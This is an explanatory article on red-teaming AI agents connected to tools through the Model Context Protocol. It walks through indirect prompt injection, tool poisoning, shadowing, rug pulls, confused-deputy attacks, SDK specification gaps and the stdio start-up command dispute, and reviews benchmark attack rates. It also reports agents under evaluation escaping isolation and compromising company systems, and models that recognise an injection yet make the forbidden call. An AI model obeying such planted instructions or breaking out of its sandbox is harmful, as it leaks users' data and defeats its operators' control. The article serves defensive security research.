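# Red-teaming AI agents that operate software: attack surfaces, specialist skills and the supply of testers

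## What is an AI agent that operates software, and what does red-teaming it mean?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by a program. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Companies connect such agents to mailboxes, databases, code repositories and ticketing systems, so a request in plain English can change a record or create a file. Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find failures before real attackers do. Red-teaming an agent means trying to make it do something its owner has forbidden, using inputs that a real attacker could reach.

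### The agent loop

For example, an AI office assistant at a mid-sized company might have three tools, which let it read mail, query the customer database and file tickets with the support team. An employee types, "Anna Berg says we billed her twice. Check, and open a ticket if she is right."

1. The host, which is the application the employee has open, assembles a text for the model. It holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the conversation so far and the new request.
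2. The model reads this text and produces output. The output is either an answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Here it is a call to the mail tool with the search term "Anna Berg".
3. The host recognises the tool call, applies whatever checks its developer has built in, perhaps asks the employee to confirm, and has software execute the call.
4. The result, in this case the full text of Anna Berg's e-mail, goes into the text that the model reads (its context).
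5. The model runs again on the longer text. It queries the database, finds two charges, calls the ticket tool and finally writes an answer to the employee, which ends the loop.

The model only writes text. The host turns some of that text into actions on the mailbox or the database, so the host can still block a forbidden action. In step 4, an e-mail written by a stranger sits in the same text as the developer's instructions while the model picks its next action. Computer-use agents, which work through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, run the same loop with clicks in place of tool calls.

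### One exchange over MCP

Each tool has to be connected to the host. Developers used to write a separate connector for every pairing of model and data source. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of the field's security problems (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), calls this the M × N integration problem. Three assistants and four data sources need twelve connectors, but only seven implementations if they all support one common protocol. For a large part of the industry, that protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The project that maintains it counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main SDKs, the code libraries that implement the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use, since automated builds fetch the same library repeatedly, but MCP is clearly widespread.

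In MCP, the host is the AI application, and a server is a program that offers tools or data. A client is a connector inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. If the office agent's mail, database and ticket tools are on three servers, its host runs three clients. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the host keeps the full conversation and each server receives only the context it needs. The ticket server should therefore receive the text of a ticket but none of the employee's other mail, unless the model copies some of that mail into the ticket.

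To find out which tools the ticket server offers, the client sends it a request named `tools/list`. The server returns an entry for each tool, with a name such as `create_ticket`, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool expects. The host merges the entries from all its servers into one registry and gives it to the model. When the model picks `create_ticket` and writes the arguments, the client sends them in a second request, `tools/call`. The server runs its code and returns a result, such as "Ticket 4812 created", and a flag showing whether the call failed. The host adds the result to the model's context, and the loop continues. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) and other accounts written before the protocol's July 2026 revision begin with a handshake in which client and server agree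 on versions and features. The revision removed the handshake, and each request now carries that information itself.

The specification defines two standard ways to send these messages, called transports. With stdio, the host starts the server as a process on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text through the process's standard input and output. With Streamable HTTP, the server runs independently, often on another company's computers, and the client sends each message as a web request to a single address. The messages mean the same thing with either transport, but the choice affects who can reach the server.

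Servers can offer more than tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) sorts the three kinds of offering by who controls them:

| What the server offers | Who decides to use it | In the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools: functions that take actions | The model | Query the customer database |
| Resources: data that supplies context | The application | The layout of the database's tables |
| Prompts: reusable templates | The user | A menu item, "Summarise this customer's history" |

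The design deliberately lets the model decide when to use a tool, which is also the reason to worry about it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human should always be able to deny a tool call. In standards language, "should" is weaker than "must", so a developer with a reason may depart from the recommendation. The protocol's overview page tells hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce this. Whether the office agent asks before it files a ticket therefore depends on the people who built its host, and a tester has to try it to find out.

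### Instructions hidden in data

Suppose Anna Berg's e-mail also contains a paragraph, in white type on a white background, with instructions for any AI assistant that processes the message to look up another customer and include that customer's details in the ticket. The company's ticket system mails a copy of every new ticket to the customer concerned. If the model complies, Anna Berg receives the other customer's personal data, even though she has never had access to the agent.

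Indirect prompt injection redirects an agent's actions through instructions hidden in content it reads, whereas in direct prompt injection the attacker types the instructions into the chat. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists web pages, documents, e-mails and tickets as carriers of the hidden instructions. If an office agent reads one of these and copies the instructions into a ticket it writes, they may reach the next agent that reads the queue.

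The model can treat the e-mail as something to act on, like the employee's request, because it has no built-in separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and a badly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the structure of the command before the user's input goes in, so the database can never read that input as a command. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions, the employee's request and Anna Berg's e-mail are all part of that sequence. *Adaptive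 Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. It adds that natural language has no grammar that would allow this, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Developers still try to draw the line by wrapping outside content in markers, labelling it as untrusted, warning the model about it, or training the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and both above anything a tool returns. These measures make attacks harder, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that they do not add up to a hard security boundary, because the model only tends to respect the labels. That is a weak defence against an attacker who can keep trying. *Systems Security Foundations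 for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an attacker can run an optimiser, a program that searches automatically for wordings that get through. Even without an optimiser, if a defence stops 99 attempts in 100 and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 e-mails gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

For now, the claim that the problem has no solution should probably be treated as a conjecture. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims a mathematical proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space with no enforced separation. However, it is a single preprint, and such a proof would leave open how often attacks succeed against a good defence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at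 Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the flaw. The conjecture is enough for a tester, who should assume that some wording will work.

Better labels would not solve the whole problem, because agents are often supposed to follow instructions they come across. If the employee types "do what Anna asks in her last email", the agent should follow the instructions in that email, but only up to a limit that nobody has written down. For this reason, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* predicts that even a true separation of instructions from data would stop a large share of injections but not all of them.

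David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a security term for a component that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. He cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, once the office agent had opened Anna Berg's e-mail, it could look up only her account. The model might still obey the hidden paragraph, but the lookup would fail.

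Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows what can happen without such a limit. It asked its user to approve many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but not `ping`, a harmless-looking command that checks whether another computer responds. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a malicious instruction hidden in a code file could get the agent to read secret keys from the developer's machine and leak them through the address lookup that `ping` triggers. The attack worked only because the model followed an instruction it should have ignored and the host left `ping` off its list of commands that need approval.

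### Who might attack the office agent

**The user.** Employees type directly into the agent, and some may want access their job doesn't allow. An employee could try to talk the agent into revealing its standing instructions or a stored password, or into running a database query the employee isn't allowed to run. Gaire and colleagues count insiders among the main threats to MCP systems, since everyone who can use the agent can use a tool's permissions, even if they are too broad.

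**One kind of attacker writes content that the agent reads.** This could be Anna Berg or anyone else who can e-mail the company. Such an attacker needs no account or knowledge of the model's internals, only a fair guess at what the agent will read and which tools it has. Almost anyone with an e-mail address could therefore attack an agent that reads incoming mail.

**The operator of the ticket server** sees the arguments of every call and writes every result. The operator also writes the descriptions that the model reads to choose tools, which permits an attack called tool poisoning. The operator may be dishonest from the start. Gaire and colleagues also describe developers who alter a tool after people have installed it, suppliers who slip changes into an installer or update, and outsiders who set up a server that imitates a trusted one.

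**Someone on the network** may be able to attack a server that uses HTTP, even one running on the employee's own machine, but not one that uses stdio, which involves no network connection. In DNS rebinding, for example, an attacker's web page makes its own domain name point to the visitor's computer, and the browser then lets the page's code send requests to a server running there. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires servers to check which website a request comes from, and recommends that local servers accept only local connections and that all servers authenticate whoever connects.

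One person can hold several of these positions. Some failures involve no attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents being evaluated internally with some safeguards reduced escaped their isolation and compromised systems at both companies. The paper recommends limits on an agent's actions that hold whether the cause of a failure is an attacker, an error or the model's own aims.

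### What red-teaming an agent involves

Red-teaming starts with a statement of what the agent must not do, because without one nobody can tell a successful attack from odd behaviour. For example, the office agent might be forbidden to let one customer's data reach another or to create a ticket that no employee asked for. The tester then takes one of the four positions, uses only what a person in that position would have, and tries to make the agent do something forbidden.

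Testing a chatbot for harmful text is a narrower task. A tester can find the failure by reading the reply, for instance when a model explains how to build a weapon. An agent's text can make the outcome look worse or better than it was. The model may write a tool call that would leak a customer's record, but the host may block it, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count an action that the system blocks before execution as a security violation. Or the model may reply "I have opened the ticket" after opening one that contains the wrong person's data, so the tester has to check the ticket system.

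A conventional penetration test looks for flaws in software and its configuration, such as a missing login or a field that accepts database commands. Agents need that test too, because an MCP server is ordinary code with ordinary bugs. But the usual scanners fall short, according to Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from the Chinese company Tencent on its open-source testing framework. The scanners' databases lack entries for much AI software, and irregular version numbers, such as one popular program's build number b7824, prevent scanners from telling whether a known flaw applies. The worst risks, however, don't depend on bugs. Anna Berg's e-mail could succeed even if every part of the office agent worked as its programmers intended. Yang and colleagues observe that such weaknesses are visible only while the agent runs, and that reading the source code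 will not generally reveal them.

A fixed benchmark runs the agent, or at least the model, against a set list of tasks and attacks. Because every system faces the same list, people can compare scores, but a good score shows resistance only to those attacks. A red team works on one agent, with its particular tools and permissions, and changes its attacks when they fail. Adapting the attacks matters because defences that do well against known injections have failed once attackers adapted to them. People use the term "red-teaming" differently, though. Yang and colleagues apply it to a module that runs more than 26 attack methods over sixteen datasets, which others would call a benchmark.

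## How does a shared tool protocol enlarge the attack surface?

A shared protocol changes who supplies an agent's tools. If the office agent's developers write every connector themselves, they also write each tool's description for the model, and they know which tools will run together. With MCP, the company can add an outside developer's server in minutes, and the model then reads that developer's text alongside everything else in its context.

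### One flaw, many systems

With 10 applications and 20 tools, a common protocol replaces 200 custom connectors with 30 implementations. A bug in a custom connector exposes one pairing of application and tool, but a bug in a tool's MCP server exposes all 10 applications that use it. A bug in a widely used SDK could expose nearly everything. Defenders also benefit, because one fix protects everyone who installs it, and 200 separately written connectors would probably contain more bugs.

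Reuse also makes attacks portable, so an attacker who writes for one framework can expect much of the work to carry over to others. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran 45 attack scenarios through eleven frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and through OpenAI's programming interface with no framework on top. In nine of these twelve set-ups, between 23.4% and 26.1% of attacks succeeded. The results are so close because, as the code shows, none of the twelve checks a tool's description before passing it to the model. Results for individual models varied more, and the success rate of attacks on Llama 4 Maverick differed by up to 36.5 percentage points among the nine.

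### A poisoned description in the office agent

Programmers read the documentation of an ordinary programming interface, and software checks the format of each request. In MCP, the model reads the documentation while it decides what to do. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) identify this in *MCP-DPT* as the main difference from conventional interfaces, because a tool's name, description and input format can steer the agent before any tool has run. The description is free text, with no limits on its length or content.

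Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in this metadata. The security company Invariant Labs described it in April 2025. Suppose the office agent's owner adds a fourth server, a free one that looks up public holidays, from a developer nobody at the company knows. The description of its only tool begins with an accurate sentence about holidays, but further down it includes an invented rule that every new ticket must be copied to a certain outside address. The model now has this rule in its context whatever the employee asks.

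An employee then asks about Anna Berg's double billing. The model reads her email, finds the two charges and writes a call to `create_ticket`. The customer and the summary are correct, but the field for copies contains the attacker's address. The ticket server isn't malicious, but it has no basis for rejecting the call, so the ticket system emails Anna Berg's billing details to the attacker. The holiday tool never ran, so a log of its calls would be empty.

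A confirmation dialog might protect the employee if it shows the extra address. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that users must scroll sideways in Claude Desktop's dialog to see long values in full. They also expect people who approve many calls a day to stop reading the dialogs.

Some vendors don't regard this as a flaw in their software. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported a related problem in Microsoft's AutoGen framework, Microsoft replied that the attacker must already control the MCP server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes such servers as trusted. The reply is partly right, because a malicious stdio server already runs on the user's own machine and can often read the user's files without any help from the model. Poisoning is most useful to an attacker whose server is remote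 or confined, such as the holiday server, which can reach the customer database only through the agent.

### Servers that share one context

MCP's architecture limits what each server receives, but the model reads text from all of them. With *n* servers, each can influence the agent's calls to the other *n* − 1, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) directed routes. The office agent's three servers have 6 routes, adding the holiday server raises that to 12, and eight servers would have 56. Many of these routes are harmless, because an attacker would gain little by corrupting a request for public holidays, but a tester who examines the servers one at a time doesn't test any of the routes between them.

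Tool shadowing uses these routes. A malicious server's tool interferes with a trusted tool on another server, either by imitating it or by adding rules for its use, as the holiday server did. Huang and colleagues reserve the term for imitation, while *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) follows Invariant Labs in treating shadowing as a kind of tool poisoning. Imitation and added rules need different defences. The framework Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios before anything reached the model. This check would not have stopped the holiday server, whose tool had a unique name.

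In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) measured how the attack success rate rises with the number of servers. When the attacker controlled one server, 47.8% of attacks succeeded if it was the only server and 78.3% if it was one of five. They used older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1), so the increase is more informative than the rates themselves.

They also measured how separating the servers affects both attacks and the agent's work. With no separation, 61.3% of attacks from one server on another succeeded and the agent completed 94.2% of its tasks. When the host blocked all data flow between servers, attack success fell to 8.7%, but task completion fell to 61.8%. The office agent could not do its job under that rule, since it has to move information from the mail server to the database and then to the ticket server. When the user was asked before each transfer,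 31.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 87.4% of its tasks, assuming users read what they approve. A standing instruction to the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation was much less effective, and 47.2% of attacks still succeeded.

### Tools that change after approval

Suppose someone at the company reads the holiday server's description, finds it harmless and approves it. Three months later the operator adds the rule about tickets. The host fetches the new description at the start of the next session and gives it to the model without anyone reviewing the change. This is a rug pull, in which a server changes a tool after people trust it.

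If the server runs on its operator's computers, the company using it has no update to install that would alert it to a change. Local servers can change too. Maloyan and Namiot found that 73% of 127 installation guides told users to run code directly from a GitHub address, with no step to check that it was the code they expected.

A partial remedy is easy to implement. The host can store a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool description when someone approves it, and stop if the hash later differs. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined does this. The maintainers of the MCP SDK rejected the researchers' report on rug pulls, replying that the protection lies in "host-side review of tool calls". That division of labour is defensible, but it leaves the check to hosts built on frameworks that don't perform it either. The check also detects only changes to the description,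 so an operator who keeps the text and changes the code behind it would pass.

### Acting with someone else's rights

The employee is allowed to read the company's customer records, but the holiday server's operator and Anna Berg are not. The agent works with the employee's rights even when it is following an outsider's instructions, which is the confused deputy problem from David C's account of prompt injection. Attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios of this type succeeded in 25.7% of runs, close to the 27.2% for their main group of poisoned descriptions.

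MCP can add a second deputy, a server that uses its own privileges on behalf of its callers. A ticket server, for example, may sign in to the ticket system with its own account and then have to decide which requests may use that account's rights. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) points out that the protocol does not require a server to authenticate its caller or tie a request to an identity. It describes one server that runs Git commands with its own privileges for any program that can reach it.

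Stricter authorisation would keep strangers from calling the ticket server directly, but it would not stop a call prompted by the poisoned description, because that call comes from the employee's real agent with valid credentials. To refuse it, the host would need to identify the source of the text that prompted it. Maloyan and Namiot note that the model's context mixes the output of all servers without tracking where each part came from.

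### How often does poisoning work?

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test, a benchmark called *MCPTox*. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 genuine tools and used language models to help write poisoned tools to add alongside them. For each case, they put the poisoned description into the model's instructions together with the genuine tools, sent a harmless request, and recorded which tool calls the model wrote. An attack counted as a success only if the model used a genuine tool for the malicious action. The paper gives a total of 1,348 cases, but its counts by type of attack add up to 1,497.

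Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most successful method, at 46.7%, was to alter one detail of an action the user had requested, as the holiday server does with the copy field. Attacks that made the model take an extra action alongside the user's request succeeded 26.7% of the time. Models almost never detected the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the added text.

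*MCPTox* also shows that testers can't simply reuse attacks written for tool results. Wang and colleagues moved attacks of this kind from InjecAgent, an older benchmark, into tool descriptions and tried them on the small model Qwen3-8b. At most 0.1% worked, compared with 41.8% of their own attacks on the same model with its reasoning switched on. They attribute this to the InjecAgent attacks containing only an action, whereas an effective description also needs a condition for when to act and a plausible reason.

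These rates cover calls that models wrote but the tests did not execute, with no host to block them or ask for approval. Huang and colleagues tested conditions closer to what a user would experience. In November 2025 they connected seven finished applications, which they call clients, to a malicious server and tried four poisoning attacks on each: reading secret files, logging the user's activity, creating a phishing link, and downloading and running a script. They rated each result safe, partial or unsafe.

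| Client | Model | Safe | Partial | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | Several, at the default setting | 0 | 0 | 4 |

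Huang and colleagues summarise this as success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. The range is correct if only complete successes count, but on that basis four other clients also score 0%. With four attacks per client and no repeat runs described, one different outcome would move a client's score by 25 percentage points. Two of the five unsafe results come from the script attack, which Cursor and Cline carried out "when explicitly instructed". If that means the tester asked for the script, these two results are weak evidence about hidden descriptions. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the phishing test because their text terminals can't produce a disguised link, not because they defended against poisoning.

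The same paper rates tool poisoning as a critical threat, scoring it 46.5 out of 50. The researchers assigned the points themselves, based on factors such as damage and ease of discovery. They acknowledge that the scoring is subjective, so the score can help rank threats but shouldn't be read as a measurement.

Shaikh and Montaruli provide the best recent figures. In July 2026 they ran their 45 scenarios against 18 models in all twelve set-ups, with software that carried out the tool calls and a dummy server to catch stolen data. Overall, 22.9% of valid runs ended in a successful attack. The model made far more difference than the framework:

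| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resist these attacks better than its older ones. Opus 4.8 also refused explicitly in 223 runs, citing the poisoned description, which is a large change from the refusal rates in *MCPTox*. But in 4 of its 10 failures, Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection in words and then made the forbidden call anyway. All 45 scenarios derive from published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar attacks, and a new technique might succeed more often.

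Such tables are not directly comparable because they use different attacks and different rules for counting a success. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in *MCPTox* and 3.6% of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure how well each model does its ordinary work without an attack, so a low score could come from a model that handles tools badly.

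Two general claims from the earlier research now look doubtful. The first is that more capable models are easier to poison because they follow instructions more closely. Wang and colleagues found this pattern, as did *When the Manual Lies* (2026), in which GPT-4o carried out nearly 100% of the attacks. In the July results the pattern holds for Mistral's models but reverses for Anthropic's, so training against such attacks probably matters more than capability. The second is Huang and colleagues' claim that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their clients ran different models, so the comparison can't separate the client's effect from the model's. The July results don't rule out that host applications can limit attacks, since a finished application can add dialogs and file permissions that a bare framework lacks.

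Better models may not help against every kind of malicious tool. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks through tools that web pages offer to agents, comparing two older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with three newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Most attacks that depended on a persuasive description were less effective on the newer models. But when an attack only required a malicious tool to be among those offered, the newer models still called it in 94% to 100% of trials.

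### Is plain function calling any safer?

Developers can give a model tools without MCP. In function calling, the developer writes the tool definitions into the application and connects each one by hand. The model still reads descriptions and results as text and acts with the user's rights. A sceptic could therefore argue that MCP adds no new security problem.

Two experiments have compared MCP with direct function calling, and their results conflict. Maloyan and Namiot ran the same attacks both ways and measured success rates of 52.8% through MCP and 26.4% through direct calls. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, ran 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models and found function calling worse, at 73.5% against 62.59% for MCP. Their overall rates mix prompt injection with conventional attacks such as malformed data and denial of service, and MCP did worse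 on the attacks aimed at the model. Maloyan and Namiot were promoting an extension to the protocol that would fix the problem they measured. Their result also lacks a clear mechanism for attacks that involve a single server, because the route by which malicious text arrives should make little difference if the model receives the same text and tools.

Neither experiment shows whether MCP makes a given attack more likely to work. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) leaves a similar question open for software flaws, since nobody has yet compared MCP's pattern of flaws with that of other tool protocols. The stronger argument against MCP is that it gives outsiders more opportunity to poison tool descriptions. They can publish a server and wait for someone to install it, whereas with function calling they must first get the text into the developer's code.

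A common format also helps defenders, because one scanner could read every tool description as it arrives. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they recommended another tool by name, as honest documentation often does. The attacks that got past it used other languages, invisible characters or the wording of a company policy, or arrived in a tool's results, which the scanner doesn't check. A scanner is worth having despite the false alarms, but an attacker can rewrite a description until it passes.

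So far the inspection point is mostly unused. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain, for example, replied that its library should pass on exactly what the server supplies and was the wrong place for validation. Rostamzadeh and colleagues mapped existing defences onto six layers of an MCP system and found protection concentrated on the tools, with little in the host, the network connection or the supply chain.

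MCP mostly spreads risks that agents already had, such as injection through e-mail and the confused deputy problem, across more systems and more combinations of tools. Shadowing is a partial exception. Hand-written tools can also interfere with one another, but usually one team wrote them and could test them together. MCP adds a standard way for outsiders' text to enter the model's context as a tool definition while the agent is in use, and to change later without anyone's approval. Remote tool poisoning and rug pulls depend on that feature, and any other protocol that loaded outsiders' tool descriptions at run time would have the same problem.

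## Which weaknesses lie in the protocol's rules, libraries and servers?

Tool poisoning can succeed even if every program follows MCP's specification, and many programs don't. The specification leaves a lot to developers, the SDKs implement only part of it, and some people put servers on the internet without a login. An attacker can often use these gaps without fooling a model.

### How much does the specification require?

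The specification uses "must" for obligations, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, counted 275 such clauses in a mid-2025 version. Of these, 59 are obligations for everyone, 78 are obligations only in certain circumstances, and 138 are recommendations or options.

They conclude that 78.5% of the clauses are optional in practice, since a developer can escape a conditional obligation by avoiding the condition. This overstates developers' freedom. For example, some MCP servers pass users on to an outside service under one fixed identity. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires such a server to get the user's consent for each newly registered client. A developer can avoid this requirement only by building a different kind of server. If conditional obligations count as binding, the optional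 share falls to about half.

Their main example is the protocol's recommendation that a server notify its clients when its list of tools changes, if it has declared that it can announce such changes. The TypeScript SDK sent this notification. The Python SDK had a function for sending it, but the code that adds a tool never called it. If the holiday server used the Python SDK, its operator could carry out a rug pull without the office agent's client being notified. Yang, Bai and Lu call this silent prompt injection.

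The Python SDK does omit the notification, but this does little for the attacker described, who controls the server and could remove the notification from any SDK's code. Repairing the Python SDK would therefore not stop the attack. The notification would be more useful for detection, because a host could treat an unannounced change as suspicious. But many of those alarms will be false as long as honest Python servers change their tools without announcing it.

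### What ten SDKs leave out

Yang, Bai and Lu then checked all 275 clauses against MCP's ten official SDKs. Their program first turned each SDK into a list of function calls and the conditions under which each call runs. A language model searched this list for code relevant to a clause, read that code and judged whether the SDK implemented the clause. If the code was inconclusive, the model searched again with new terms, and as a last resort it searched the whole code base. The 2,750 checks cost $541.87, or about 20 cents each.

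| SDK | Unconditional requirements flagged as missing (of 59) | Other clauses flagged as missing (of 216) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 17 | 76 |
| TypeScript | 20 | 62 |
| Go | 18 | 62 |
| Kotlin | 36 | 111 |
| Swift | 35 | 135 |
| Java | 24 | 82 |
| C# | 22 | 76 |
| Ruby | 35 | 132 |
| Rust | 26 | 90 |
| PHP | 42 | 169 |

The PHP row contains an error, because it and the 73 clauses the paper lists as implemented add up to 284. The error is too small to change the overall results.

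The paper's counts don't support its explanation for the gaps, which is that developers implement what is required and skip what is optional. Across the ten SDKs, the program flagged as missing 275 of 590 unconditional requirements (47%) and 995 of 2,160 other clauses (46%). Developers apparently skipped obligations about as often as everything else, although some of the missing clauses may bind the application or the server's operator and not the library. The researchers recommend making the most important recommendations mandatory, but these figures suggest that changing the wording alone would achieve little. Tests might achieve more, and the maintainers now require a matching conformance test before a change to the standard becomes final.

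The last stage of the analysis was meant to separate security problems from harmless omissions. It used a language model to classify whether each missing clause would let an attacker control a message's content or timing. Either kind of control was enough for an omission to count as exploitable, and 1,265 of the 1,270 did.

This result isn't credible. Human reviewers checked 20 flagged clauses per SDK and found that the SDKs did implement 14% of them. If each SDK's error rate holds for all its flagged clauses, about 160 of the 1,270 reported omissions don't exist. The filter should have removed them because they can't be exploited, but it removed only five omissions. The researchers measured the accuracy of the first stage but not of the filter. The filter's criterion is also very loose, since nearly every rule in a messaging protocol concerns what someone sends or when. One supposedly exploitable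 gap was the lack of a setting for how often to send pings, short messages that check whether a connection still works, but a hostile program could send a flood of pings whatever the setting.

MCP's maintainers acknowledged 20 of the researchers' 26 reports, which is better evidence but supports a narrower claim. The researchers filed most of the reports publicly as missing features, without saying how to exploit them. A maintainer who labels such a report "ready for work" has agreed that the feature is missing, but has not confirmed that an attack works.

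One of these reports, which maintainers gave their highest priority, concerns OAuth, the standard that MCP uses for logins to remote servers. An authorization server checks who the user is and issues a token, a string that gives its holder access. Under the specification, a client may send an MCP server only tokens issued by that MCP server's own authorization server. The Python SDK's client checked only that it had an unexpired token. The office agent could therefore send its token for the mail server to the holiday server, whose operator could try to read the company's mail with it.

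### Who is responsible for the start-up command?

With stdio, the host starts a server by running a command from its configuration. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that this lets attackers run any command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes the problem as a design decision, not a coding error.

OX Security's researchers first noticed this behaviour in GPT Researcher, a program that lets users set up their own stdio server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* reports that they entered an ordinary operating-system command where the program expected one that starts a server. The program ran the command, then returned an error because no MCP server had started. The researchers traced the behaviour through a LangChain library to MCP's official code. They found that the official SDKs for every supported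 programming language also let configuration settings run commands.

OX Security's argument is that a flaw in a shared library needs a fix in that library. Its researchers ran commands on six companies' live services and made more than 30 disclosures to affected projects. These led to ten CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) rated high or critical. They argue that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security specialists, can't each be expected to discover and solve the same problem. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a post on a security blog, lists the four remedies they proposed:

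- start servers only from a manifest, a fixed description of what to run, and not from free text
- block high-risk programs by default
- require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before a start-up command can include changing input
- have marketplaces accept only servers with a manifest signed by a verified developer

Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour and not a valid vulnerability, because a user must explicitly approve the change to the configuration file. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio connectors, and left responsibility with the developers who use them. flyingpenguin quotes similar views from LangChain, which said that application authors must check untrusted input, and from the makers of FastMCP, another MCP library, who said that starting a process is what stdio is for.

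Who is right depends on who supplies the command and whose computer runs it. An employee who edits the configuration on their own laptop gains nothing, because they could already type the same command into a terminal. On a hosted service, the person filling in the form may be a stranger running commands on someone else's computer. Anthropic's reply covers the first case but not the second, in which the person giving permission is the attacker. OX Security therefore found serious flaws in services that let outsiders choose the command. Its headline figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers measure how widely people use the code, not how many systems an outsider could attack this way.

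Tom's Hardware describes the fault as the SDKs' failure to sanitise their input, but sanitising would be difficult here because the input is supposed to be a command. Blocking dangerous programs would also be of limited help. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, notes that people commonly start local servers with `npx` or `uvx`, which can download a package and run it. An SDK that allowed those two programs would let an attacker run any package published for them. The "dangerous mode" looks more useful, because it requires one line of code from honest developers and makes them notice the risk. Anthropic would not decide on such a change alone, since it gave MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025.

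A tester needs to find every route by which someone else's text can reach a start-up command. The route might be a settings page, an imported configuration or a file in a code project. It might also be the agent itself, if hidden instructions can get it to edit the configuration. Cursor, a programming tool, relies on the user to click "accept" before such an edit, so the tester should check what the user sees before clicking.

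The dispute also shows why CVE counts are a poor measure of how many flaws MCP software has. One design decision produced ten entries because several products inherited it. Google, by contrast, called the problem in its Gemini CLI a known issue and assigned no CVE. A rising count may reflect more flaws, more researchers looking for them, or more vendors willing to assign CVEs.

### Servers on the open internet

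Nicolás Padilla, an independent researcher, searched for public MCP servers in July 2026. His scanner collected addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records, package registries and internet-scanning companies, and tried the MCP handshake at each address. Over four runs it confirmed 640 servers, about 3% of the 21,000 that the scanning company Censys had counted in May. He then used a second program to send requests to 414 of them and look for signs of flaws.

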